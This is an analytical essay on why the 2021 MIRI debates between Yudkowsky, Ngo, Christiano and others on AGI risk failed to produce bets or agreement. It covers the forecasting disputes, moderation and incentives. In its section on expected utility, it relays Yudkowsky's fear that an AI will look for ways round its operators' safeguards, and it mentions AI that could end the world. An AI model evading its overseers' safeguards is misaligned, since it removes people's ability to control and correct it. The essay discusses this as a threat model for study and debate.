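On 4 October, Ngo tried to find a test by arguing that narrow AIs would become better at scientific research than a village idiot before anyone built AGI. Yudkowsky suspected that training neural networks would not get that far without also producing a good deal of general intelligence. Ngo called this a strong prediction. They replaced the village idiot with a person at the tenth percentile of human intelligence, and Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 was nowhere near that level. Ngo agreed about common sense but was much less confident about abstract scientific reasoning. This disagreement looked testable, because GPT-3 and suitable people were both available in 2021.

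The log in Ngo and Yudkowsky shows what happened to the idea over the next half-hour.

| Time | Ngo's proposal | Yudkowsky's response |
|---|---|---|
| 15:52 | Name something clear-cut that the person can do and GPT-3 can't | Making sense at all, or inventing a handaxe; Ngo doubts that such people invent handaxes |
| 16:00 | Find out how much training in economics the person needs to match GPT-3's answers | With enough money on offer, the person could learn to talk more cogently than GPT-3 in a narrow area |
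| 16:02 | Give the person one introductory textbook, then quiz both | Far too little; a year of practice with an editor would be closer |
| 16:08 | Allow a month with the textbook, then ask what inflation is and whether printing money raises it | GPT-3 did not learn from textbooks; the person should study 1,000 Reddit arguments and learn to write convincing ones |
| 16:15 | Wait for a later GPT that can hold its own in debate with an economics professor | It could do this with points from the internet and still be unable to do science |
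| 16:20 | Consider narrow AIs that produce well-reviewed scientific papers; Ngo infers that Yudkowsky's view allows them, as he has little trust in reviewers | He wonders whether this has happened already, recalls only hoaxes written by hand, then finds a report of MIT students who fooled journals |

In discussing the proposals up to 16:08, Ngo and Yudkowsky agreed that a person with some amount of training would beat GPT-3 on some questions, but they disagreed about which training made the comparison fair. This seems fixable, since an experimenter could have tested people after a week, a month and a year of study, and both men could have predicted the results beforehand. But when Ngo asked what percentage of people could beat GPT-3's answers after a month with a textbook, Yudkowsky typed a shrug. Ngo suggested 0.5, 5 or 50, and Yudkowsky replied that humans cannot pass as calculators either.

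The last two failed for a deeper reason. Yudkowsky thought that fluent talk about economics has no more to do with scientific talent than a calculator's perfect arithmetic does. His reason was that universities already produce many papers that rearrange scientific sentences without adding to knowledge. He therefore saw little significance in any test that was practical to run. The feats he did consider significant, such as inventing nanotechnology, would come at about the same time as AGI. Ngo said the position did not seem unreasonable but made it "harder to produce tests that we have opposing predictions on".

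After a break they tried mathematics. Ngo predicted that mathematics would turn out like Go, and that AI could do it with shallow methods. Yudkowsky also thought mathematics was shallower than science, and Ngo observed that they weren't finding strong disagreements there either. Yudkowsky did commit to one prediction, that GPT-4 would not write reasonable science papers that were actually correct. He was pretty sure of this, and nearly as sure about a GPT-5 built the same way with more layers. Ngo did not take the other side, and had said a few minutes earlier that training a language model on papers until it produced credible ideas about nanotechnology seemed to involve a rather magical step.

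### Looking for bets with a go-between

Cotra was present for the longest search, on 21 September, and spent much of it explaining Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views to each other. Christiano told Yudkowsky to pick any topic. Yudkowsky said that he too would predict that computer chips would stay on trend for three more years. When Christiano said he planned to extrapolate trends everywhere, Yudkowsky answered that a superforecaster, someone with a proven record of accurate forecasts, could do the same, and that he could just ask one himself. Christiano replied that if their methods agreed on every question before the end, neither could have the better record.

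Yudkowsky then offered what he called a weak general prediction, that the time AI takes to go from barely managing a narrow task to surpassing the best humans would keep getting shorter, as it had from chess to Go. Christiano was delighted and began suggesting domains, such as coding and robotics. But he also expected these periods to shorten, to years rather than the decades that chess and Go had taken. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky resumed later that week, Yudkowsky described how he expected such a bet to fail. In the exchange he imagined, he would point to the shortening times, Christiano would agree to bet on that trend continuing, and Yudkowsky would have to protest that "that is MY trend".

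Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for differing predictions about the design of AI systems. Yudkowsky thought that reaching AGI would take at least one big new idea, not just larger models. Christiano listed some possible changes and asked him which were big. Yudkowsky called several of them big, and Christiano noted that by this standard the field already made more than one big change a year. Yudkowsky replied that big changes that work are much harder to find. Since Christiano also expected designs to keep improving, counting big changes would not distinguish their views.

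Cotra made the best proposal of the series, which was to take a basket of benchmarks and bet that more than a certain number would improve faster than the growth in model size implied. This suited Yudkowsky's position because he expected surprises but could not say where. Christiano had already said that any way of counting upward breaks in trends would give them a bet, and Cotra thought she could find someone to do the legwork. Yudkowsky agreed in principle but was pessimistic about settling the terms. He expected any given benchmark to stay on trend, partly because researchers aim at benchmarks. He also thought that he and Christiano would both look up how often trends had broken before and start from the same number.

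He preferred to work backwards from the end and ask which events would make each of them worry that the other was right. They hid some of their numbers behind spoiler tags to avoid influencing each other. Yudkowsky said that a single AGI project costing more than $50 billion would look a little more like the world Christiano expected, and that at $10 trillion the evidence might favour Christiano's view by 20 to 1. Christiano said that signs of Yudkowsky's world would include slow growth of the AI industry, and AI that looked very smart but added little value.

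Yudkowsky also suggested, as a test, a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a then-unproved conjecture about prime numbers. He thought it could easily come before AI had much effect on the economy. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that the proof would come before sustained world economic growth of 7% a year, and guessed that Yudkowsky's figure was over 90%. But Yudkowsky was confident only that growth would not reach that rate before the world ended. He gave the proof perhaps a 65% chance of coming before then if there was plenty of time left, and 40% if there were only about five years. On 24 September Christiano said such a proof would not surprise him much, so it was of little use as a test.

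That afternoon they came closest to a real difference in their predictions. Christiano said he would be very surprised to see a clever idea within a few years that helped more than quadrupling the computing power. They checked this against the transformer, the network design behind GPT-3. By Christiano's reading of the original paper, the transformer had matched earlier translation systems with about a hundredth of the computing power for English to German and about a tenth for English to French. Unlike Yudkowsky, he did not expect more gains that large. He agreed that if DeepMind beat Google's other AI lab tenfold on translation the next year, it would count significantly against his view.

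Yudkowsky was increasingly optimistic, and proposed rehearsing the bet with an imaginary DeepMind announcement in 2023. The difficulties were practical. Christiano wanted to know how good Google's existing translator would be by then, and whether the new product would have a real market. Yudkowsky doubted that any lab would publish the comparison they needed for an expensive model. By the end, Christiano noticed that the hundredfold figure surprised him too. He counted it as evidence against his view and tentatively kept his prediction. They stopped for the day without writing down a bet.

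### EfficientZero

On 3 November Yudkowsky pointed to EfficientZero, a new program that had learned to play Atari video games from 100,000 frames, about two hours of play. MuZero, DeepMind's earlier system, had needed vastly more frames to reach its best scores. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, he wrote that the result, if true, seemed to be "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view as applied to present-day AI. He added that it came from the most AGI-like part of the field, where DeepMind had made a substantial effort.

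Shah looked at the paper and worked out that EfficientZero's average score was about 2.7 times the previous best. This was a bigger deal than he had first thought, but it still didn't feel crazy to him. Yudkowsky said scores were the wrong measure and wanted to know how many frames the older method would need to catch up. Gwern estimated that the most efficient version of MuZero would need about four times as many.

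Christiano did not think this falsified anything. By his rough estimate, methods had improved fourfold two years earlier and twofold the year after, so another fourfold gain was within the normal range. The previous best system at learning from so few frames came from a small academic group and was not MuZero. EfficientZero largely combined that group's way of predicting the game with MuZero's way of searching for moves. Christiano did count 8 of the 27 games tested as showing progress clearly faster than the trend. He also said the result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had put a similar effort into the same problem and failed.

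Christiano's main objection was to treating a single event as decisive. Suppose he gives a 10% chance to a jump like this in any particular case, and Yudkowsky gives it 20%. One jump doubles the odds in Yudkowsky's favour, but every ordinary result moves them back by a factor of 90/80, or 1.125, so six are enough to cancel the jump. Christiano said that Yudkowsky could not gain much by citing isolated surprises unless he explained how he gave them higher probabilities without losing as much on all the ordinary outcomes.

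Ngo made a better argument on Yudkowsky's behalf. DeepMind seemed to regard Atari games, and learning from little data, as steps towards AGI. If Christiano expected smooth progress because people work hard on whatever leads to AGI, then DeepMind's neglect of this problem should count against his view. Christiano thought it quite possible that DeepMind found this benchmark uninteresting. Shah, who worked there, was confident that at least some of the relevant people found it interesting.

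Yudkowsky then asked whether Christiano's view depended on AGI emerging from the crowded mainstream of research. Christiano said that something like that was essential to it, and that a big application arising from a clever insight in a field where few people worked would seriously challenge his view. He would be very surprised if the Atari paper proved crucial to robotics. This is a fair answer, but it left most tests of his theory to the future. Yudkowsky complained that whenever he tried to name an event, Christiano said the current world was too unlike the conditions he expected. Yudkowsky admitted that it was similarly hard to name one for his own view. Christiano didn't accept that they were in the same position, because he expected to make better forecasts than Yudkowsky in practically any category they could specify.

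They tested this on machine translation. Christiano's median forecast for 2024 was that machines would translate text in real time about as well as a fairly skilled bilingual person typing as fast as they could. He expected this to earn little money, which Yudkowsky's view also allowed. Christiano asked why an unexpected idea should be so much more likely to overturn steady progress in AGI than in translation. He suggested that they might disagree about how good translation would be by 2024. Yudkowsky was not sure that this was their disagreement, and proposed that they argue about the past instead. They moved on to the evolution of human intelligence, and neither man was satisfied with EfficientZero as a refutation.

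### How far the failure was mutual

Yudkowsky replied that the moderates were asking about the part of the future he claimed to know least about. He told Ngo that between 2008 and 2015 he had made no particular predictions about what AI would be able to do before AGI. His model was not supposed to supply them, except in the rare cases where something was predictable. Astral Codex Ten gives an example of how this could be reasonable. Suppose an AI's effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a minor paper, but when it goes from 66 to 200, the AI transforms society. Someone could understand why the later jump would matter so much without having any unusual predictions about the earlier one.

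Yudkowsky acknowledged that he had few distinctive expectations about the near future, so the two sides largely agreed on the central fact in the moderates' explanation.

Yudkowsky also had grounds for saying that Christiano was hard to pin down. Christiano's best-known forecast, the four-year doubling of world output, might not be tested until very late. When Yudkowsky asked what could not happen before the doubling, Christiano said that his view strictly ruled out only things that would themselves have caused it. Much of Christiano's view concerned industries with huge investment, and in 2021 the AI labs were not close to paying for themselves. Yudkowsky pointed out that, in his own view, the world could end before the labs reached that point.

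The failure to make distinctive predictions was in a sense mutual, because each man thought his own theory was the ordinary one that fitted the present and waited for the other to predict something strange. Christiano said he understood this symmetry. He also admitted that bets on figures might show who knew more about an industry rather than whose way of thinking was better.

Christiano put much more effort into making forecasts than Yudkowsky did. He gave medians and probabilities for almost anything Yudkowsky asked about. He forecast that the chipmaker Nvidia would lose ground to other companies exposed to AI, and stood by this while admitting that he had lost the same bet over the previous year. Yudkowsky told him, "I don't think I know numbers." He also decided that learning to beat superforecasters to prove himself was not a good use of his energy, which Christiano thought was fair.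 Yet Yudkowsky claimed that events had already discredited the other side's reasoning. He softened this in late September, saying that Christiano's style of thought seemed to do badly when he tried to use it himself, and that he did not understand how it gave one answer and not another. Six weeks later, he again claimed that the other side's reasoning had been falsified.

Christiano was right about track records, but the moderates go slightly too far when they explain the stalled debates by saying there was nothing to test. Christiano and Yudkowsky had different expectations about future advances as big as the transformer, and Cotra's basket of benchmarks could have captured part of that difference. Nobody turned either idea into a bet, but about three months after their first exchange, the two did agree on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

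According to Astral Codex Ten, Christiano's and Yudkowsky's worlds "look the same until you are dead". Some readers changed their minds anyway. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability of Christiano's four-year doubling coming first fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. In an informal survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from 5 to 7. Neither result proves that the debate caused the change, but no test had favoured Yudkowsky in the meantime. If the arguments did persuade these readers, a shortage of opposing predictions cannot be the only reason they did not persuade the participants.

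## A third explanation: how the conversations were set up and what the people had at stake

The debates may also have stalled for reasons unrelated to either side's theory. MIRI was experimenting with live text debates in front of spectators, and nobody had much practice at them. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, the two opened a follow-up conversation by discussing how to run it, and Yudkowsky admitted, "We've been very much winging it". If the way the debates were organized was at fault, the same people might have got further with a better plan.

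### Points to make and questions to ask

On 5 September, Ngo first asked Yudkowsky what types of AI he had in mind when he called alignment difficult. Yudkowsky began by saying that people who think alignment is fairly easy tend to have a procedure in mind, and that he usually argues by looking for the step they don't realize is hard. Ngo answered that he had no particular procedure in mind. He was unsure how hard the problem was, and thought the evidence of the past decade made it look easier. Yudkowsky then gave his account of pivotal acts.

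Yudkowsky reread the first log in Ngo and Yudkowsky two months later and noticed that he looked evasive. He explained in a preface that he had arrived with things to say and some guesses about where people would get stuck, while Ngo had arrived with questions. He called the mismatch a minor hiccup and thought he had eventually answered most of the questions. He wrote that it would have looked better if both men had started by stating their positions, or if he had simply answered what Ngo asked.

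It was probably more serious than that, because it lasted through all three September sessions. On the 14th, in Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky remarked that debates are nicer when the other person expects some specific thing to work, and he invited Ngo to say more. Ngo said he had mostly been trying to clarify Yudkowsky's models and would prefer to continue. Half an hour later he mentioned that he had some specific ideas about how the worries over consequentialism might not apply in practice. Soares scheduled them for after the break, following a short discussion of governments.

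Ngo never got to present them. He opened the next block with a question about expected utility theory that was meant to be quick but took fifty minutes, and the discussion then covered governments and takeoff for the rest of the session. In his closing remarks, Yudkowsky listed "ways to bypass consequentialism" among the things they still needed to discuss.

Other arguments were missing because they were being developed elsewhere. On 5 September, Ngo asked which deep patterns of thought connect proving theorems with taking over the world. Yudkowsky had been working with Cotra on a way to explain this, which made him reluctant to repeat the effort in a chat. He also didn't want to show Ngo what they had, because readers of the log would then be unable to follow the conversation. He made a proper attempt to explain it three days later.

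Publication affected Ngo as well. He had suggested that an AI might save the world by monitoring rival projects, or by producing evidence of danger strong enough to persuade world leaders. Yudkowsky thought the first was politically unrealistic and the second required superhuman manipulation. Ngo did not pursue the point, partly because he felt less expert on geopolitics and partly because public claims about it were more sensitive for him. Soares offered to strike sensitive passages from the record, but Yudkowsky worried that the rest would make less sense without them.

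Ngo finally set out his own case on 25 September, and the exchange that followed is some evidence that the earlier arrangement had held the debate back. Ngo claimed that the United States and China could stop any other country from becoming a leader in AI with about as much competent effort as it took to ban chemical and biological weapons. Yudkowsky called this wholly false. He said nobody was making large profits from chemical weapons, while an AI ban would mean closing chip factories in friendly countries and threatening former allies with military action.

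Shulman agreed that an AI ban would be much harder than a chemical weapons ban. But he pointed out that the world's most advanced chips come from a single supply chain, which depends on machines from the Dutch company ASML. On 4 October Yudkowsky wrote that this had moved him somewhat, and that controlling AI chips might take only as much cooperation as the First World War, rather than the Second, as he had been thinking. He and Shulman also both predicted that if aliens seized ASML and its suppliers, the rest of the world would take between two and ten years to replace them.

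This is a small exception to the general lack of movement, and it came nine days after Ngo put a definite claim in writing. But Issa Rice, who summarized the MIRI conversations on a personal wiki, expected the write-up to give an explicit argument for optimism and found a meandering series of points. After going back and forth through the document, Rice was still not sure what the argument was. Rice had also found the 14 September log frustrating and "jerky", because Ngo rarely gave his own opinions and it was hard to see why he was asking his questions.

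### Paraphrases that failed

Midway through the first session, Ngo asked Yudkowsky to summarize Ngo's position. Yudkowsky was not sure he could do it "in a non-straw way". He saw a huge distance between an AI that solves alignment and one that outputs proofs of theorems, and he could not explain why Ngo thought they could learn much about the first from the second. Ngo replied that he was really thinking about AIs that solve scientific problems, of which alignment was a particularly hard example. He had started with theorems only because they were a clearer case. Yudkowsky never produced the summary, but within two minutes of the request they had found a misunderstanding.

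Ngo tried to paraphrase Yudkowsky many times, both in the sessions and in the documents he wrote between them. In September, Yudkowsky came closest to paraphrasing Ngo on the 14th, when he suggested that Ngo was expecting a particular miracle to do with consequentialism. Ngo called this partially correct, but he had in mind a broad range of ways Yudkowsky might be wrong.

When Soares asked Yudkowsky for a paraphrase later that day, Yudkowsky declined, explaining that "epistemic helplessness is something I find painful to type out". But six minutes earlier, Ngo had told him that he was not advocating helplessness, only saying that the lack of successful predictions was a large warning sign and that Yudkowsky was speeding past it. A few minutes after Yudkowsky declined, Ngo added that he too was strongly against humble ignorance, though less so than Yudkowsky.

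So Yudkowsky's reason for skipping the exercise contained the kind of mistake the exercise could have caught. If he had written down that Ngo believed in epistemic helplessness, Ngo could have corrected him at once. Instead they moved on, and the misunderstanding came up again after publication. *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* quotes a later exchange in which Yudkowsky suggested that Ngo had been raised to expect certain standards of powerful theories. Ngo answered that Yudkowsky was still ascribing too much modesty to him, and asked him to assume "I'm at least making a more interesting error than that".

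### The argument over "main argument"

Yudkowsky also felt misrepresented. He corrected single words in Ngo's summaries, and on 10 September he wrote that he was puzzled by how often Ngo treated whatever Yudkowsky had just talked about as Yudkowsky's "Key Thing". This reminded him of a wider failure among effective altruists to pass an ideological Turing test for MIRI, that is, to describe its views well enough to be mistaken for people who hold them.

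He offered two explanations that he called uncharitable. People might find it comfortable to imagine MIRI as a group of oddballs obsessed with an unpersuasive concept. Or they might prefer to think that he overrated the concept, when really they were stuck on a side issue and he had to keep explaining it to them. He admitted that believing someone else is stuck on a side issue can be flattering too.

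Ngo replied that he had emphasized the comparison between an AI and a time machine because Yudkowsky had described the time-travel story as a key moment in his own understanding, and consequentialism because it kept coming up. If consequentialism wasn't central, he wanted to know what role it played. Soares answered in his notes that day that Yudkowsky saw the points about consequentialism as obvious background facts, and that they took up so much time because many people in the community disagreed with them.

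The dispute resumed in November, when Shah drafted a newsletter summary that called the case Yudkowsky had made to Ngo "his main argument". Yudkowsky asked people not to use that phrase unless he had used it himself. He had tailored his answers to Ngo and would have emphasized other points if asked different questions. In his preface to the first log, written the same day, he asked readers to replace phrases like "Eliezer's main reply is" with "Eliezer replied that".

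Shah accepted the correction but asked what kind of argument it was. Refuting it would hardly change Yudkowsky's overall view if it was one of several independent reasons to expect doom, but would make a big difference if it was his main argument with some emphases added for Ngo. It might also be something he rarely thought about that had somehow become the topic. Shah said he would just write "His argument in this particular dialogue" if Yudkowsky couldn't tell him which it was. The summary published in the Alignment Newsletter (2022) uses almost exactly that wording.

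Yudkowsky was right that a reply to one person's doubts can look like the basis of a whole worldview when someone else summarizes it. But Shah's question needed an answer, especially in conversations meant to find cruxes. The moderates could not tell whether winning the argument about consequentialism would have changed Yudkowsky's mind about the danger.

Shah also had trouble when he stayed close to Yudkowsky's words. He described Yudkowsky as finding it plausible but unlikely that fairly shallow AI could do better alignment research than humans. Yudkowsky said this was "just not plausible". Shah had taken "plausible" from the 8 September log, where Yudkowsky called a similar possibility one of the "more plausible advance-specified miracles". Yudkowsky meant that the argument was implausible, not that Shah had misdescribed it, but Ngo had to ask which he meant.

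### Moderation and temper

Soares moderated lightly. He joked after the first session that Ngo and Yudkowsky were doing all his jobs for him, and he opened the second by saying he would mostly stay out of the way. His interventions often helped, though his request for paraphrases on the 14th did not.

| When (2021) | What Soares did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 Sept, 11:31 | Proposed that they debate AI directly and point out the difficulty of teaching the ideas whenever it came up | Both agreed, and Yudkowsky flagged an instance an hour later |
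| 8 Sept, 13:43 | Suspected a misunderstanding and asked Ngo to paraphrase Yudkowsky | Ngo did so, Yudkowsky corrected one phrase, and Soares stopped worrying |
| 14 Sept, 14:16 | Warned Yudkowsky about ad hominem remarks | Ngo explained what he had meant and they carried on |
| 14 Sept, 14:43 | Restated Yudkowsky's view as a denial that the world would spend long with "half-capable" AI | Yudkowsky thought this too confident, then gave a concrete test that Ngo found useful |

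The test in the last row was to make two strawberries identical down to the cells and put them on a plate. Yudkowsky thought the first AI able to do this would also be able to end the world. Ngo had spent about twenty minutes trying to learn what Yudkowsky thought a safer system couldn't do, and this was the clearest answer he got.

Yudkowsky wanted Soares to shut down abstract digressions, but Ngo was not so sure, because "some of the abstractions are doing a lot of work". By the end of the day, Yudkowsky was a little surprised at how badly he had followed his own advice to stay concrete, and he nominated Soares to interrupt him, or both of them, when they became too abstract. Rice liked how Soares framed the issues but wished he had been more heavy-handed.

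A stricter moderator would have had to decide what counted as a digression, and Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed about that. Yudkowsky saw the fifty minutes on expected utility as a distraction from specific errors he could correct. Ngo was asking whether the theory behind those corrections deserved so much confidence. Soares thought they might have found a disagreement about what one may conclude from a given set of observations. Cutting the discussion off would have saved time but favoured Yudkowsky's view of what the debate was about.

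Soares gave his warning about ad hominem remarks during an argument about Covid-19. Yudkowsky had cited the pandemic as evidence that governments respond to a crisis with astonishing incompetence. Ngo suggested it might also show that governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of great harm. Yudkowsky said he didn't know what to do when people talked like this, and added, "This isn't sane." After Soares stepped in, Ngo explained that he was showing that Yudkowsky had picked out the pessimistic interpretations, not predicting that governments would act this way.

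Ngo's role as questioner had made it hard for Yudkowsky to tell whether Ngo was suggesting an idea or stating a belief. The exchange became more productive after the outburst. Ngo asked what could have led anyone to forecast the severe lockdowns in many countries, and Yudkowsky said he had not forecast them or even realized they were an option. Ngo then steered the conversation away from Covid, so they never discussed what Yudkowsky's failure to forecast the lockdowns implied for his pessimism about governments.

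In another irritated moment, Yudkowsky sarcastically called Ngo an "evenhanded judge" while asking whether he had demanded predictions from Christiano's essay too. Discussions around the debates also became heated. In the comments on *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, one critic apologized for having been "needlessly aggressive, status-focused and uncharitable", and thanked Ngo for persuading them to apologize. Ngo himself stayed courteous, and Soares praised both men for their charity and curiosity. Bad temper took up some time, but none of the September sessions ended because of it.

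The debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano helps show how much the set-up mattered, because Christiano stated his own position from the start and Cotra was there to explain each man's views to the other. They still did not converge, though better paraphrasing might have helped Yudkowsky follow Christiano's reasoning. Ngo's disagreement is harder to explain by the set-up, because he could summarize Yudkowsky's argument well enough to satisfy Soares and still did not believe it.

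### Jobs, money and reputations

A reviewer on LessWrong who had helped edit an early version of the first log gave a blunter explanation. The reviewer found the pessimists' arguments convincing and thought many others in the field did too, but that the field could not take them into account because many people's jobs and funding depended on the arguments being false. If they were true, it was no longer obvious that alignment research organizations or student groups should exist, and people who agreed on this might still disagree about what to do next. The reviewer had spent about two years building up this community and now considered that one of the biggest mistakes of their life.

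Funding depends on which view donors hear. In the discussion around *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which concerns a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, one critic of the pessimists' campaign described trying to win over a potential donor. The donor took the danger seriously and could have doubled philanthropic spending on AI safety, but the conversation was "a total misfire" because the donor thought AI safety meant stopping AI development.

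The reviewer's argument fits the field better than these debates. It is about people who find the case for doom persuasive and go on working as if it were false. Ngo and Christiano said they did not find the case persuasive, and they gave reasons that others could examine. Their jobs may have made those reasons look better to them than they were, but the logs contain no evidence of this.

The pessimists also had something to lose. Yudkowsky had been warning about AI for many years, and his standing depended on having seen what others missed. MIRI relies on donations, and in its 2025 appeal it credited donors with making the book and its launch campaign possible. Donors might give less if catastrophe came to look unlikely.

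On the other hand, Yudkowsky's pessimism was an admission of failure. He told Ngo that he had once tried to set up a project to build a safe AI, and that he now thought the world was nowhere near able to build one. Someone who only wanted to protect his reputation might have preferred to say that his institute was close to a solution.

One LessWrong commenter accepted that being wrong would be inconvenient for both camps, but thought this applied more to the pessimists. The commenter wrote that many of the researchers working on present-day AI systems had changed their minds several times, whereas Yudkowsky and MIRI seemed to do so only under tremendous pressure. The commenter added that knowing more about MIRI's internal debates could reverse this judgement.

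The participants hardly discussed any of this with each other. The essay *What just happened?* attributes such silences to the field's strong norms of charity and its fear of criticizing powerful people. It says these kept the community from working out who was reasoning from self-interest. In the September sessions, Yudkowsky came closest to raising the subject with his two uncharitable explanations, but they concerned social status rather than salaries.

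Both men had changed their minds about AI before, despite whatever they had at stake. Ngo wrote that he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky already had a public reputation when deep learning changed his views. Incentives do not explain why the behaviour of new AI systems changed their minds more than hours of argument with each other.

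## Whether a theory must make advance predictions to be trusted

Ngo and Yudkowsky had both changed their minds when new AI systems surprised them, so they agreed that events can count against a theory. They disagreed about what counts in its favour. Ngo wanted advance predictions, claims derived from a theory and recorded before the outcome is known. Yudkowsky thought retrodiction, a theory's account of facts people already know, could justify a good deal of confidence when there was little other evidence.

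This disagreement underlies the failed search for bets. Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for an event on which their predictions differed, while Ngo was asking how far anyone should trust a theory that has never successfully predicted an event. He was asking about expected utility theory, on which much of Yudkowsky's picture of capable minds depends.

### Fifty minutes on expected utility

In a discussion with Yudkowsky on 14 September 2021, Ngo asked how much the predictive successes of economics support expected utility theory, and whether the theory had any other predictive successes. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo space programme was much deeper evidence. He said natural selection had trained "protein blobs" to run around the savanna, and they also went to the moon. He thought that anyone who linked utility mainly with economics understood it far too narrowly.

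He was compressing an argument that a moon landing would be astonishing if human minds were bundles of separate tricks for life on the savanna, but less so if they contain a general ability to weigh outcomes and look for ways to reach them. But Ngo had asked specifically for predictions that people had made with the theory and that had come true.

Yudkowsky said there were few advance predictions, because people had usually reached the same predictions earlier by shallower reasoning. He gave the example of evolutionary psychology, which explains human minds by what helped human ancestors to reproduce, and which predicts that people will enjoy activities associated with reproduction. He imagined a sceptic who thinks this means dressing up for dates, learns that it means orgasms, and objects that everybody already knew people enjoy them. Yudkowsky said that no other theory of the mind specifically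 predicts this enjoyment, and that the sceptic overlooks this only because the fact is so familiar.

Ngo accepted that most of what a good theory predicts is already known. But people have also drawn new predictions from the theory of evolution, and he thought expected utility theory should yield them too if it was as powerful as Yudkowsky believed. Yudkowsky predicted that a large neural network trained until it solves many novel problems will tend to attach weights to outcomes and to possible courses of events, then multiply those weights to divide limited resources between competing plans. Nobody could check this prediction in 2021, and Ngo repeated that he was asking for successful advance predictions.

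Yudkowsky predicted that people will want some things more than others, think some possibilities more likely than others, and prefer actions that are likely to get them what they want. He sounded exasperated but meant it, and he said his expectation of disaster came from nothing more exotic than this. If a regulation stops someone from making money in one way, the theory predicts that they will look for a way round it. He fears that an AI will likewise look for a way round its operators' safeguards.

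Ngo objected that any theory can make the same sort of claim about the unknown as about the known. Yudkowsky said this was true only when someone derives the predictions wrongly. Ngo replied that whether Yudkowsky had derived his correctly was what they were arguing about.

Yudkowsky thought people who missed what he saw as obvious evidence lacked a sense of how else the world might have looked. If evolution had not shaped minds, organisms might as easily want to roll down hills as to reproduce. Likewise, if strong optimization for outcomes did not produce minds that map out possible futures and choose between them, humans would not think that way.

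Ngo's main argument, at 13:24, was that people easily fall for a theory that fits the known data elegantly, and then greatly overestimate how much the data favour it. He called the falsifiable predictions used in science "approximately the only reliable way" to prevent this, and said Yudkowsky seemed unconcerned that expected utility lacked them. Yudkowsky said he had written about this years earlier in the Sequences. In his experience, people used the lack of a good enough advance prediction as an excuse to reject evolutionary psychology and some very predictable dangers of AGI. Ngo pointed out that many people have also misapplied evolutionary psychology, and that it is very hard to tell who has done so without asking them for advance predictions.

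Yudkowsky then asked what could convince Ngo of a theory this simple if it were true. Ngo expected a deep theory to help explain things in unexpected areas. Yudkowsky answered that there are only two major data points on general optimizers, natural selection and humans. In his view, people can either reason as well as possible about those two, even though everyone already knows how they turned out, or profess great modesty and then forecast confidently from some other, unstated theory.

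Ngo, by contrast, thought that with so few cases, it was a major omission that nobody had used a theory of intelligent agency to predict anything new about either of them. He would have understood if Yudkowsky had called this an unfortunate weakness. Yudkowsky said he would love a theory with detailed, confirmed predictions that no other theory made, and that he would also like ten billion dollars and a drug that raises IQ by 20 points. Ngo had the stronger argument. The shortage of data points did not rule out new predictions, because natural selection, though a single process, has produced countless organisms that nobody has examined with utility theory in mind.

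Yudkowsky asked whether numbers, addition and probability were deep theories too. Ngo said they were, and that all three had led to successful novel predictions. Yudkowsky asked for an example from probability, and Ngo offered most applications of the central limit theorem (roughly, that the sum of many independent influences follows a bell curve). Yudkowsky replied that he should then get credit for every algorithm that uses expected utility, such as those for deciding when to stop looking at offers and accept one. He thought such credit was too easy to earn, and not very relevant to what appears inside an AGI. Ngo thought such cases were better than nothing but reflected the theory's shallower properties.

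Yudkowsky said his case was less certain than thermodynamics, where he could just tell people that they can't build a perpetual motion machine and there would be no debate. Someone lost in a forest, he argued, works out which way is probably north and sets off with less confidence than they would have with a map, rather than waiting for a forest theory that has passed controlled experiments. He added that political superforecasters do well on murkier questions than these, often without any clearly stated theory.

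Ngo replied that he thought they were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so it mattered that the theory that implied they were lost had weaknesses. He could also have objected that superforecasters, even if their theory is weak, have a track record, which is the kind of evidence he was asking for.

Soares called this difference over evidence a possible "meta-crux" that could explain why Yudkowsky had concentrated his probability on one outcome and Ngo had not. The two debaters then chose to move on to the topic of governments.

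Yudkowsky complained that people apply the demand for advance predictions selectively. As he read it, much of Christiano's essay on takeoff explains why nobody should expect its theories to fit even the known pace of human evolution, and he doubted that Ngo had held this against it. The complaint has some force, since failing to fit known facts is a worse fault than fitting them but predicting nothing new. But Yudkowsky also gave credit for advance predictions. On 4 October, in Ngo and Yudkowsky, he said that GPT-3's abilities were some evidence for the views of Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, because Amodei seemed to have made something like an advance prediction about them.

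### Gravity, probability and George Soros

The argument resumed after the log was made public, in written comments that Shah and Yudkowsky reprint. Yudkowsky thought Ngo had conflated two different kinds of idea. Newton's theory of gravity is an empirical theory, and long after Newton it led astronomers to Neptune. Yudkowsky thought Ngo had assumed that probability theory, because it is also respectable, must have had a similar success, and had searched for one until he thought of the central limit theorem.

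Yudkowsky considered the search for advance predictions a mistake. He argued that people trust probability and arithmetic as valid ways of reasoning, for different reasons than they trust a theory of gravity. It would have been confused to ask Newton to justify applying calculus to the planets by presenting some precious object it had produced, as an alchemist might. Yudkowsky thought people should instead ask how they know that a real thing is close to the abstraction used to describe it.

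Yudkowsky was right that no observation could refute arithmetic. If two raindrops merge into one, we learn only that addition is the wrong way to count drops that merge. Observation can't refute the theorems about money pumps either. But those theorems can't settle whether training produces neural networks that come close to maximizing expected utility. Yudkowsky's forecast is an empirical claim, so it needs evidence of its own.

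Yudkowsky's 2008 case for recursive self-improvement shows how even a sound abstraction can mislead a forecaster. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Ngo remarked that a correct argument about the wrong subject becomes incorrect if it rests on the unstated assumption that nothing else will make the abstraction less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said there was a lesson in this about stating such assumptions explicitly.

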